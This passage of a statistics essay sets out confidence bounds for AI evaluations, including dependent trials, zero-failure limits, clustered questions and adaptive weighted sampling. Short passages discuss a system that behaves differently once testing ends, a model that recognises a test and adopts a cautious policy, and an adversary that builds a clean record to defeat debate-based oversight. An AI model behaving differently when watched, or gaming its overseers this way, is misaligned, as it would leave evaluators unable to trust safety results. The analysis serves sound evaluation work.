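The inequality doesn't restrict what happens on trial n + 1. Suppose an agent's success probability was 0.6 for 500 trials and 0.84 for the next 500, so m̄ is 0.72. An interval from 0.677 to 0.763 is correct because it contains m̄, although the success probability was never inside it. On the next trial, the success probability could be 0.84, or 0 if the agent has just deleted a file it needs. To draw conclusions about later trials, the evaluator needs a further assumption that links them to the earlier ones. Either a fixed conditional mean or a limit on how much the conditional mean can change from one trial to the next would be enough.

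The target also depends on what the history includes. NIST's 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, measured across the wider population of similar questions. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from a very large pool and runs each in a fresh session. If the history before each trial includes the question, m_t is the success probability on that question, and m̄ is the benchmark accuracy. If the draw of the question is part of the trial, m_t is the average success probability over the whole pool, which is the generalized accuracy. The inequality applies in both cases, so the same interval covers each target with probability at least 95%, though the probability that it covers both at once may be lower. The result for generalized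 accuracy requires questions that were actually drawn at random, so if experts picked them by hand, the interval applies only to benchmark accuracy without further assumptions.

### A correct and an incorrect sentence

An evaluation report could correctly state the result for the agent above as follows:

> The average score over the 1,000 trials was 0.72. Each trial had an expected score given what had happened before it, and we estimate that the average of these expected scores was between 0.677 and 0.763. The method we used to calculate this range misses the true average in at most 5% of evaluations.

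This sentence is incorrect:

> There is a 95% probability that the agent will succeed on between 67.7% and 76.3% of future tasks.

A 95% confidence interval from the inequality is for the expected score on the trials that were run. The 95% describes the method, which produces intervals that contain the expected score at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that one finished interval contains that score. Extending the claim to future trials requires an assumption that links them to the trials that were run. Even with that assumption, the interval may miss the future success rate more often, because that rate is itself subject to chance.

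*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) correctly explains that, under repeated sampling, 95% of the computed confidence intervals contain the true value, whereas a Bayesian credible interval, which requires a prior, contains it with 95% posterior probability. But the lay summary published with the paper makes a common mistake by describing a confidence interval as the range in which a model's score would fall 95% of the time if one reran the benchmark many times. In large samples of independent scores, the average of a second sample falls inside the usual 95% interval around the first average only about 83% of the time, because both averages vary.

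### Standard errors from the central limit theorem

Most published benchmark results come without a confidence interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. When people who evaluate language models do give error bars, they mostly use the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed.

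Miller set out this approach in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (November 2024). Miller treats the questions as independent draws from a large hypothetical population and estimates the population mean with X̄. The standard error is the sample standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, and the 95% interval is X̄ ± 1.96 standard errors. For binary scores, the standard error simplifies to √(X̄(1 − X̄)/n).

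For 1,000 binary scores, Miller's half-width is 0.031 if the average is 0.5 and 0.019 if it is 0.9. The Azuma-Hoeffding half-width is 0.043 in both cases because it does not depend on the variance. Freedman's inequality is a martingale bound that uses the variance.

The gap can be much larger when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions. In one of Miller's examples, the difference between the two scores on a question has variance 1/9, and 969 questions give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.03. The half-width is then about 0.021. A difference between two scores can lie between −1 and 1, a range of length 2, so the Azuma-Hoeffding sample size is 2 ln(2/δ)/ε², or about 16,700 questions for the same half-width.

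Miller's narrower intervals are only approximately valid, and Bowyer and colleagues tested how good the approximation is on small benchmarks. They drew 100 values of a model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. For each value, they simulated 200 sets of independent right-or-wrong answers at each benchmark size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the experiment five times and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should.

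Some of these misses come from scores of 0% or 100%, which have a standard error of 0 and so produce an interval of zero width. When the true accuracy is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of such a score on n questions is 2/(n + 1), which is 2% for 100 questions, 18% for 10 and 50% for 3. Coverage in this simulation therefore can't exceed 82% with 10 questions or 50% with 3.

There is some disagreement about where the approximation becomes acceptable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies it above 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a threshold and argue that better methods are just as easy to use. For a single model and independent binary scores, they recommend a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, which contains every p that satisfies

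|X̄ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

This uses the variance that the scores would have if p were the true value, so the interval does not shrink to a single point when X̄ is 0 or 1. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate, after simulating evaluations with 15 to 100 items. He advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the scores, because they were too narrow in nearly every case. However, the Wilson interval has no coverage guarantee. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that its coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95% but fell to 89% for 11 trials and a true rate of 0.95.

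The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, does have a guarantee for independent trials. It consists of the values of p that make neither a count as low as the observed one nor a count as high improbable. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice, although it is much narrower than the Azuma-Hoeffding interval:

| Method | Dependence it allows for binary scores | 95% interval, 90 of 100 correct | 95% interval, 100 of 100 correct |
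| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central limit theorem, Miller's version | None between questions | 0.84 to 0.96 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | None | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.96 to 1 |
| Exact binomial | None | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.96 to 1 |
| Azuma-Hoeffding | Any, if the target is the average conditional mean | 0.76 to 1 | 0.86 to 1 |

Binary scores with a fixed conditional mean are independent, so an evaluator who assumes a fixed success probability can use the exact binomial interval for pass rates. The Azuma-Hoeffding interval is useful when scores are graded or when the success probability varies with the history.

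The methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small benchmarks don't address that second case. Their simulations use either independent questions or questions in related groups, and one answer doesn't affect the next in either setup. Miller also covers related groups, by assuming independence between groups instead of between questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that ignoring the grouping reduced coverage to 51% when 100 problems came from only 10 templates.

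The central limit theorem has versions for martingales, which don't require independence. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives large-sample intervals for the average conditional mean of dependent scores, provided, among other conditions, that the total conditional variance grows without limit. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses a martingale central limit theorem to analyse estimates of language model performance. These results let evaluators use the variance without assuming independence, but they are approximations that improve as n grows. The Azuma-Hoeffding guarantee holds for every n, including the small samples for which Bowyer and colleagues found the normal approximation inadequate. With 10 trials, however, the half-width is 0.43, so the interval is nearly useless.

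### No failures in 1,000 trials

Safety tests often end without a failure. If an evaluator scores each failure as 1 and sees none in 1,000 trials, the one-sided Azuma-Hoeffding limit at δ = 0.05 is 0 + 0.039. The evaluator can then claim only that the average failure probability is below 3.9%.

For independent trials with the same failure probability p, the exact limit is much lower. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)^1000, which is at most 0.05 when p is at least

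1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.0030.

The upper limit is therefore 0.3%. For general n it is 1 − δ^(1/n), or roughly 3/n at δ = 0.05, an approximation known as the rule of three. A two-sided 95% interval puts half of δ in each tail. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that the upper end is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 0.37% for 1,000 trials. The central limit theorem gives an upper limit of 0, which is plainly wrong.

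*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact limit to sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful outputs. If none of 520 prompts elicits a harmful output, the limit is 0.57%. If none of 2,100 does, it is 0.14%. A test with no harmful outputs is still weak evidence against rare failures. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs in 73% of 313-prompt tests.

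*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the corresponding planning rule that n independent trials without a failure support the claim p < ε when (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 0.05, this takes 2,995 trials. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality would require about 1.5 million, because its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the exact limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### The 0.3% limit when failure probabilities vary

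A version of the exact limit holds for any dependence between trials, although the original derivation assumes independence when it multiplies 1,000 equal probabilities. Let p_t be the probability of a failure on trial t given the history, and let p̄ be the average of p_1, …, p_n. The p_t may change in any way from trial to trial.

Start with L_0 = 1, and after each trial multiply by 1{no failure}/(1 − p_t), where 1{no failure} is 1 if the trial passed and 0 if it failed:

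L_t = L_{t−1} × 1{no failure on trial t} / (1 − p_t).

Given the history, L_{t−1} and p_t are known numbers, and the trial passes with probability 1 − p_t. Hence

E[L_t | F_{t−1}] = L_{t−1} × (1 − p_t)/(1 − p_t) = L_{t−1}.

So L_t is a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative, and E[L_n] = 1. (If p_t = 1, set L_t to 0. The process is then a supermartingale and E[L_n] ≤ 1, which is all the proof needs.)

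A single failure makes L_n equal to 0. If there are no failures, L_n is 1 divided by the product (1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_n). By Markov's inequality, L_n reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, and therefore

P(no failures, and (1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_n) ≤ δ) ≤ δ.

It remains to turn the product into an average. The geometric mean of the numbers 1 − p_t never exceeds their arithmetic mean, which is 1 − p̄, so the product is at most (1 − p̄)^n. If p̄ ≥ 1 − δ^(1/n), then (1 − p̄)^n ≤ δ, and the product is at most δ as well. It follows that

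P(no failures, and p̄ ≥ 1 − δ^(1/n)) ≤ δ.

An evaluator who claims p̄ < 0.3% only if all 1,000 trials pass is therefore wrong in at most 5% of evaluations, however the failure probabilities depend on earlier trials. The rule of three still holds because 1 − p_t ≤ e^(−p_t), so if the product of the factors 1 − p_t is above 0.05, the sum p_1 + … + p_n is below ln 20, or about 3.

The limit still applies only to the trials actually run. Suppose a safety filter loads correctly in 90% of sessions and then blocks every forbidden action, but blocks none when it fails to load. If the evaluator runs all 1,000 trials in one session, there is a 90% chance of no failures. The failure probability in such a session is 0.1 on the first trial and 0 on every later one, because the first pass shows that the filter has loaded. The average is 0.01%, well below 0.3%. But the chance that the filter fails in a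 new session is 10%, so an evaluator who treated the trials as independent evidence about new sessions would make a false claim in 90% of evaluations. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, for software in general, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can in the worst case lead to dangerously optimistic reliability claims.

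The proof covers only the case of no failures. If the evaluator plans to report the exact binomial limit for whatever number of failures occurs, varying failure probabilities can break the guarantee. Suppose an agent has a failure probability of 0.6% per trial, which drops to 0 for the rest of the test if the agent has had no failures by trial 499 or exactly one by trial 790. In the first case p̄ is 0.2994%, just above the exact limit of 0.2991% for no failures. In the second it is 0.4740%, just above the limit of 0.4735% for one failure. The two cases have a combined probability of 7.6%, which exceeds the permitted 5%. Real agents are unlikely to behave like this, but a guarantee for every history has to cover it.

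The evaluator can avoid the problem by dividing δ in advance. Assigning 0.025 to the no-failure limit raises that limit from 0.30% to 0.37%. The other 0.025 is used for a one-sided Azuma-Hoeffding limit, which applies if there are any failures and is 4.3 percentage points above the observed failure rate.

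## When the assumption fails

Suppose a test environment has a 5% chance of starting with a hidden fault, such as a missing file, that makes every trial fail. Without the fault, trials fail independently with probability 1% each. An evaluator runs 1,000 trials in one session and scores each failure as 1. Before the session starts, every trial has the same failure probability:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595.

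This 5.95% is also the average failure rate for users whose sessions start with the fault equally often.

The conditional mean is 5.95% only on the first trial. A single pass rules out the fault, after which the conditional mean is 1% for the rest of the session. If the first trial fails, the probability of the fault rises to 0.05/0.0595, or 84%, and the conditional mean also rises to about 84%. After a second failure the conditional mean is 99.8%.

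The half-width for 1,000 trials is 0.043, so the 95% interval contains 5.95% only if a session has between 17 and 102 failures. A session with the fault has 1,000 failures, so its interval misses 5.95%. The 95% of sessions without the fault average 10 failures each, and the chance of 17 or more is 2.6%. The interval contains 5.95% in 0.95 × 2.6%, or about 2.5%, of all sessions.

The inequality still holds. The average conditional mean is about 1% in a typical session without the fault and 99.9% in a session with it, and the interval almost always contains the value for that session. It is a mistake to read the interval as a confidence interval for 5.95%.

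More trials in the same session make this mistake worse. With 100 trials, the half-width is 0.136, and the interval contains 5.95% in about 95% of sessions only because it is so wide. With 10,000 trials, it almost never does. The extra trials measure the current session more precisely but give no information about how often other sessions have the fault. The standard deviation of the observed average stays at or above 0.216 however long the session is. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once needs 59 separate sessions.

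### Questions that share a source

Reading-comprehension tests often ask several questions about one passage. A system that misunderstands the passage is likely to get many of them wrong, so results for questions about the same passage are not independent.

Statisticians describe the strength of this effect by the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the correlation between two scores from the same group. If each score has variance σ², the total for a group of m questions has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ². Its variance is therefore

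mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which is 1 for independent questions. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions whose average would have the same variance.

Miller computed standard errors with and without this correction for Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large. On RACE-H, with about three questions per passage, it was 1.10 times as large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9. Its effective sample size is about 130, and the correction widens a typical 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. The three leading models score within one point of each other, so this interval is too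 wide to separate them.

Grouping can also change which comparisons a benchmark is large enough to settle. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of adjacent models in a ranking. Four pairs were unresolved when the analysis treated questions as independent, and six when it allowed for shared topics. The number of questions needed to resolve one pair rose from 432 to 13,621.

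Qiu tested sets of 100 questions drawn from different numbers of source templates in GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a school maths problem from each template. The average score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points with 100 templates, and 9.24 points with 10 templates and 10 variants of each. The Azuma-Hoeffding half-width for 100 trials is 13.6 points, or about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 templates. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, even this wide interval would miss the score on the whole question pool in about one test in seven.

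### One blind spot behind many votes

An error in a single grader can affect every score in a test. If the grader rejects correct answers in a particular format, a system that uses that format will appear to fail throughout. Grading each answer several times with the same grader and taking the majority result may not help, because all the grades can share the same error.

The same problem arises in a proposed method for supervising AI systems. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe a debate in which one system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. Their guarantee that an honest prover can win holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. They suggest making arguments stable by voting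 across many independent pieces of evidence. The protocol does not check that the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish this by other means.

A 2026 post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out what happens when independence fails. Let each of n votes be wrong with probability p < 1/2. If the errors are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a wrong majority to exp(−2n(1/2 − p)²). For 100 votes and p = 0.1, this is about 10^(−14). Suppose instead that a shared blind spot occurs with probability 0.1 and makes every vote wrong, and that otherwise every vote is right. Each vote still has an error rate of 10%, so checking each source's error rate separately reveals nothing unusual. But the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many votes there are.

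Weaker correlation also limits the value of extra votes. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which never exceeds 1/ρ when ρ is positive. A correlation of 0.01 therefore limits any number of votes to the equivalent of 100 independent ones, at least as far as the variance is concerned. (In the hidden-fault example ρ is 0.83, so 1,000 trials in one session are worth 1.2 independent trials as evidence about the 5.95%.)

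The post then uses Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, to bound the probability of a wrong majority as the number of votes grows:

σ² / (σ² + (1/2 − p)²), where σ² = ρp(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.56%, which is hundreds of billions of times the bound for 100 independent votes, even though the variance is the same. An effective sample size can therefore be used to calculate a standard error, but it should not replace n in Hoeffding's inequality.

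The post wrongly says that its all-or-nothing blind spot attains this bound. For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the worst case is a milder blind spot that occurs about 0.56% of the time and makes just over half the votes wrong. The formula is still a valid upper bound, but when all votes are perfectly correlated it gives 36%, while the true probability of a wrong majority is 10%. The post proposes estimating ρ from past debates and rejecting a vote if the bound is too high, but it acknowledges that a patient adversary could first build up a clean record.

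### Memory, updates and the end of testing

Memory can create lasting differences between runs that start out identical. An agent might begin with one helpful note and one harmful note. On each task it picks a note at random, succeeds if the note is helpful, and then adds another note of the same kind. This process is a Pólya urn. Averaged across runs, every trial has a success probability of 0.5, but within a run, early outcomes make similar outcomes more likely later. After 1,000 trials, every number of successes from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, and the Azuma-Hoeffding interval contains 0.5 in only 8.5% of runs. The scripts that agents carried from task to task in the study by Froger and colleagues could have a similar effect, though real agents can also correct their mistakes.

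If a provider replaces the model during a test, the interval estimates an average over both versions. An evaluator who knows when the update happened can analyse the two parts separately. With 500 trials per version, each interval has a half-width of 0.061, or 0.066 if both intervals must be correct together with 95% probability.

A system may also change its behaviour when testing ends. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no test can rule this out from results collected beforehand. Suppose an attacker starts to interfere with a system only after it receives a certificate that nobody can revoke. Until then, its results have the same distribution as those of a system that nobody attacks, so both systems pass any test equally often, however strict the test is. The guarantee remains correct for behaviour during the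 test, but it extends to later behaviour only if someone keeps monitoring the system or limits what an attacker can do.

A model may instead recognise the test and adopt one cautious policy throughout. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that all the trials together then provide no more information about the model's safety than this one choice of policy does. As with the hidden fault, repeating trials improves the estimate of behaviour under the policy, but not of behaviour without it.

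### Treating each group as one trial

If the evaluator knows which trials share a cause, the simplest repair is to group those trials and treat each group's average as a single score, which still lies between 0 and 1. The scores within a group can then depend on one another in any way, because the inequality requires only that the group averages have a fixed conditional mean given the earlier groups.

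With n trials in groups of m, there are n/m group scores, so the half-width is

√(m ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

which is √m times the original. For 1,000 trials in 50 groups of 20, it rises from 0.043 to 0.19. In the hidden-fault example, the evaluator could run 50 separate sessions of 20 trials. The session averages would be independent with mean 5.95%, and the wider interval would contain 5.95% in at least 95% of evaluations. A single session of 1,000 trials counts as one score, with a half-width of 1.36, and so gives no information about that rate.

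How much of this widening is necessary depends on ρ. For the hidden fault and sessions of 20, the standard deviation of the average is 4.1 times what independent trials with the same failure rate would give, close to the factor of √20, or 4.5. Qiu found much weaker correlation within groups in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where the median ρ for tasks from the same repository was 0.034. With groups of 20, this would raise the standard deviation by a factor of only about 1.3. Treating each group as one trial would still multiply the half-width by 4.5, because the range form must hold even under perfect correlation.

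Clustered standard errors account for the correlation actually present in the data. *LUCID* (2026), a method for evaluating language-model reasoning, uses them because errors in different steps and attempts on the same problem are related. The calculation assumes that the problems are independent and that no single problem dominates, and it is accurate only with enough problems. With only 11 groups, the number of sequences in Froger and colleagues' coding tests, the Azuma-Hoeffding half-width is 0.41.

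Resampling whole groups also becomes unreliable when there are few groups. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from this method contained the score on the whole pool 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% with two repositories. With one repository they never did, because variation between repositories can't be estimated from a single one. Qiu instead estimated ρ from other questions on GSM-Symbolic and from earlier submissions on SWE-bench, then widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% when the score was the success rate of single attempts. Coverage was lower for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, falling to 76% with 10 templates.

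An evaluator can sometimes avoid the problem, for example by clearing the agent's memory between tasks or selecting test items at random.

### When influence fades

Sometimes results can't be divided into cleanly separate groups, but each result's influence on later ones shrinks as the gap between them grows. For this case, Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration Inequalities for Dependent Random Variables via the Martingale Method*, bound how far the average score is likely to fall from its overall expected value. The martingale condition alone cannot provide this bound.

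They reveal the results one at a time, as in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, but allow each result to change the distribution of the later ones. Let η_ij measure how much result i can affect results j to n. To define it, take two possible values of result i after the same earlier results, and compare the two distributions of everything from trial j onwards. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, and η_ij is the largest such distance over all earlier results and both values. Changing result i can then shift the expected total score by at most

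1 + η_{i,i+1} + … + η_{i,n}.

The 1 accounts for result i itself, and the other terms account for its influence on later scores. If M is the largest of these sums over all i, then

P(|X̄ − E[X̄]| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε² / (2M²)).

The bound is simpler when the results form a Markov chain, meaning that each depends only on the one before it. Let θ be the largest total variation distance between the distributions of the next result after two different values of the current one. If θ is below 1, M is at most 1/(1 − θ). For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time after a success and 30% after a failure, θ is 0.5 and M is at most 2. The half-width for 1,000 trials is then 0.17.

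Kontorovich and Ramanan note that their constants are not the best possible. They apply the symmetric form, but their proof also bounds the gap between the expected totals for any two values of result i, so the range form applies. It reduces the half-width to 0.086, twice the half-width for independent trials. Most of the remaining increase is unavoidable, because the actual standard deviation in this example is about 1.7 times what it would be if the trials were independent.

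The evaluator still has to justify a limit on M that holds for every possible history, including rare ones, so a correlation estimated from one run is not enough. In the hidden-fault example, after two failures, the third result shows almost conclusively whether the fault is present, which affects all later trials. M is then close to n, and the bound is uninformative. A reset after every m trials would limit M to m, but the half-width could grow by a factor of m. Treating each block between resets as one trial increases it by a factor of only √m, so the bound based on M is mainly useful when there are no resets.

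### What a test for dependence can detect

A simple check for dependence is to compare the failure rate just after a failure with the rate just after a pass. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal test for binary results. A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable, as it is for independent trials with a common success probability. The test compares a model in which each result depends on the previous one with the best-fitting model of independent trials. When each result depends on the previous one, evidence against exchangeability grows exponentially with the number of trials.

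The test can also detect some changes it was not designed for. In one simulation, the success probability was 0.1 for the first 5,000 trials and 0.4 for the next 5,000. The results were independent, but the p-value fell below 10^(−20) because successes clustered in the second half. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) provides a test that also handles graded scores.

When failures are rare, these tests have little evidence to use. Suppose an agent's failure probability is 1% after a pass and 10% after a failure. A run of 1,000 trials contains only about 11 failures, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that no two are consecutive. Ramdas and colleagues also point out that no test can reliably detect a difference confined to the first trial.

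Detecting dependence in graded scores doesn't prove that the Azuma-Hoeffding assumption has failed. In the earlier sequence where 0.5 always follows a score of 1, a test would easily detect the dependence, but the conditional mean is fixed. Binary scores have a fixed conditional mean exactly when the trials are independent with a common success probability, so evidence against one condition is also evidence against the other.

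No test of a single run can find a fault shared by the whole run. Suppose a test raises a false alarm in at most 5% of runs when trials are independent, whatever their common failure probability. A session without the hidden fault consists of independent trials with failure probability 1%. A session with it consists of 1,000 failures, exactly what independent trials with failure probability 1 would produce. The chance of an alarm is at most 5% in each case, so across all sessions it is

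0.05 × P(alarm with the fault) + 0.95 × P(alarm without it) ≤ 0.05.

The same argument applies to any random mixture of independent sequences, which is why Ramdas and colleagues call testing for such mixtures "futile". It also applies to the agent with the notes, because Pólya's urn produces the same distribution of results as an agent whose success probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start and then stays fixed. *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (2022) describes tests that can detect some kinds of dependence in exchangeable data. If such a test controls false alarms for all independent sequences, it can detect only dependence that these mixtures cannot produce, such as the dependence from drawing tasks without replacement.

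An evaluator who sees 1,000 failures in a row would suspect a fault because they know how the system normally performs, not because of a pattern in the order of the results. In the 95% of sessions without the fault, there is nothing to notice. Comparing separate sessions can reveal the fault, although 20 sessions would all be free of it 36% of the time. If one faulty grader scores every session, comparing sessions does not reveal the fault, and the evaluator has to check a sample of the answers in another way.

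## Choosing test items from earlier results

Evaluators can rarely prove that a system's scores have a fixed conditional mean, but they control which item comes next. They can make the condition true by drawing each item at random with known probabilities.

Suppose a bank contains N questions, the system would score x_i on question i, and μ is the average of x_1, …, x_N. If the evaluator draws every question uniformly from the whole bank and runs it in a fresh session, the conditional mean is always μ. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, stress how little such a design assumes. The x_i are fixed numbers that can take any values between 0 and 1, and all the randomness comes from the order in which the evaluator draws them. (Without fresh sessions, a score could depend on earlier questions, and there would be no fixed x_i.)

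### Drawing each question only once

Drawing from the whole bank sometimes repeats a question, which wastes a trial if the score would be the same. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing without replacement, but then the conditional mean is no longer fixed. Before trial t, N − t + 1 questions remain, and their average score is

m_t = (Nμ − X_1 − … − X_{t−1}) / (N − t + 1).

Suppose the system would answer 7 of 10 questions correctly. If it answers the first five drawn correctly, it would answer only two of the remaining five correctly, so the conditional mean of the next result falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

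This shift helps the evaluator because a run of high scores leaves lower ones to be drawn, which pull the average back towards μ. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that, for any continuous convex function f, the expected value of f(X_1 + … + X_n) is no larger when sampling without replacement than with it. Since e^(λx) is convex, this applies to the exponential moment, and the rest of his proof still holds. With 400 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000, the 95% half-width is at most 0.068, as it would be for 400 independent trials.

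Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, call this bound very conservative when the sample is a large part of the bank. They build on a martingale argument that Serfling published in 1974. Let S_t be the sum of X_1 − μ, …, X_t − μ. The formula above then becomes m_t = μ − S_{t−1}/(N − t + 1), and substituting it into D_t = X_t − m_t gives

S_t/(N − t) = S_{t−1}/(N − t + 1) + D_t/(N − t).

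Adding up the first n steps and multiplying by N − n gives S_n as a weighted sum of martingale differences, in which D_t has weight (N − n)/(N − t). The weights are known in advance and never exceed 1. They are smallest for the earliest trials, because later draws have the most time to cancel an early surprise. The range form applies with c_t = (N − n)/(N − t), and Serfling showed that the squares of these numbers add up to at most n(1 − (n − 1)/N). The half-width is therefore

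√((1 − (n − 1)/N) × ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For 400 of 2,000 questions, the half-width is 0.061 instead of 0.068, and for 1,600 it is 0.015 instead of 0.034. Sampling without replacement helps most when the bank is small. A half-width of 0.05 takes 738 draws with replacement, but only 299 without replacement from a bank of 500 questions. Bardenet and Maillard replace Serfling's factor with (1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n), which is smaller once the sample exceeds half the bank and reaches zero when the evaluator has asked every question.

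Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead correct the scores for the shifting mean. Adding (X_1 + … + X_{t−1})/(N − t + 1) to X_t gives a score with conditional mean Nμ/(N − t + 1), a known multiple of μ. Their interval for 400 of 2,000 questions also has a half-width of 0.061.

### Weights for items drawn unevenly

An evaluator who has seen an agent fail on tasks that involve deleting files will want to run more of them. The plain average then reflects the evaluator's choices as well as the agent's ability, and importance weighting corrects for this.

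Let Π(i) be the share of item i in the population that the result should describe, and let f(i) be the system's expected score on item i in a fresh session. The target θ is the sum of Π(i)f(i) over all items. Before trial t, the evaluator uses the history to choose a probability q_t(i) for every item, draws an item I_t with these probabilities, and multiplies its score by the weight

w_t = Π(I_t)/q_t(I_t).

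Given the history, item i comes up with probability q_t(i), so

E[w_t X_t | F_{t−1}] = Σ q_t(i) × [Π(i)/q_t(i)] × f(i) = Σ Π(i) f(i) = θ.

The probabilities q_t(i) cancel, so the weighted scores have fixed conditional mean θ even if the evaluator changes q_t after every result. The weighted scores can still be dependent, even for pass/fail results, because a weighted pass can take many different values, so the scores are not binary.

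The full list of probabilities must be predictable, although the weight is not, since it depends on which item is drawn. Every item in the target population also needs a positive probability. An adaptive test that always uses the single most informative question gives every other question probability zero, and no weights can correct for that. The tester has to draw at random, favoring informative questions, and record the probabilities.

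A very small q_t(i) makes the weight very large. To prevent this, the evaluator can draw from the target distribution with probability 1 − α and from any distribution q̃_t of their choice with probability α:

q_t = (1 − α)Π + α q̃_t.

Then q_t(i) is at least (1 − α)Π(i), so no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α). A weighted score lies between 0 and 1/(1 − α), and the range form gives a half-width of

(1/(1 − α)) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

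With α = 0.3, the cap is 1.43. The half-width for 1,000 trials rises from 0.043 to 0.061, and bringing it back to 0.043 takes 2,041 trials.

Suppose 10% of an agent's tasks involve deleting files. The agent fails on 30% of these and on 2% of the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 4.8%. The evaluator, who scores each failure as 1, suspects the deletion tasks and puts the whole adaptive share of 0.3 on them:

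| | Deletion tasks | Other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the target population | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability of drawing one | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Weight | 0.27 | 1.43 |
| Failure probability | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The unweighted average has expected value 0.37 × 0.30 + 0.63 × 0.02 = 12.4%, more than two and a half times the true rate of 4.8%. After 1,000 trials, the ordinary interval around 12.4% runs from 8.1% to 16.7%, which excludes the true rate. This interval is valid for the average conditional mean of the trials that were run, but not for the failure rate in the target population. With the weights, the expected value is 0.37 × 0.27 × 0.30 + 0.63 × 1.43 × 0.02 = 4.8%, which matches the true rate.

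The wider half-width is misleading in this example because the estimate has become more precise. The standard error of the weighted average over 1,000 trials is 0.0056, compared with 0.0068 for trials drawn from the target distribution. The half-width grew because the range form accounts only for the largest possible weighted score. If the evaluator had suspected the wrong tasks, the standard error would have risen by about 20% at most, because the cap on the weights also limits how much the mean square of the weighted scores can grow.

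The standard error also depends on which outcome is scored as 1. Scoring successes as 1 instead of failures more than triples it, to 0.019, because nearly every trial then contributes its weight to the total, and the random mix of large and small weights adds noise.

The literature on active testing, which mostly concerns the cost of labelling test data, uses a related correction. *Active Testing* (2021) reports that a suitable sampling rule can greatly reduce the variance of the estimated error. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that uniform sampling is also unbiased, so active testing can improve on it only by lowering the variance.

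### Tests of explanations for neural networks

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies the weighted bound to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers often propose a simpler model as an explanation of a network. A good explanation should match the network on ordinary inputs and when someone alters the internal values of both in corresponding ways. Each trial therefore draws an input and an alteration at random, and Π is the distribution of alterations that the claim is about. Asiaee proves the bound with the range form, which avoids the factor of two that the symmetric form would add. The proof spreads the error probability over all possible numbers of trials, so the evaluator can check after every run.

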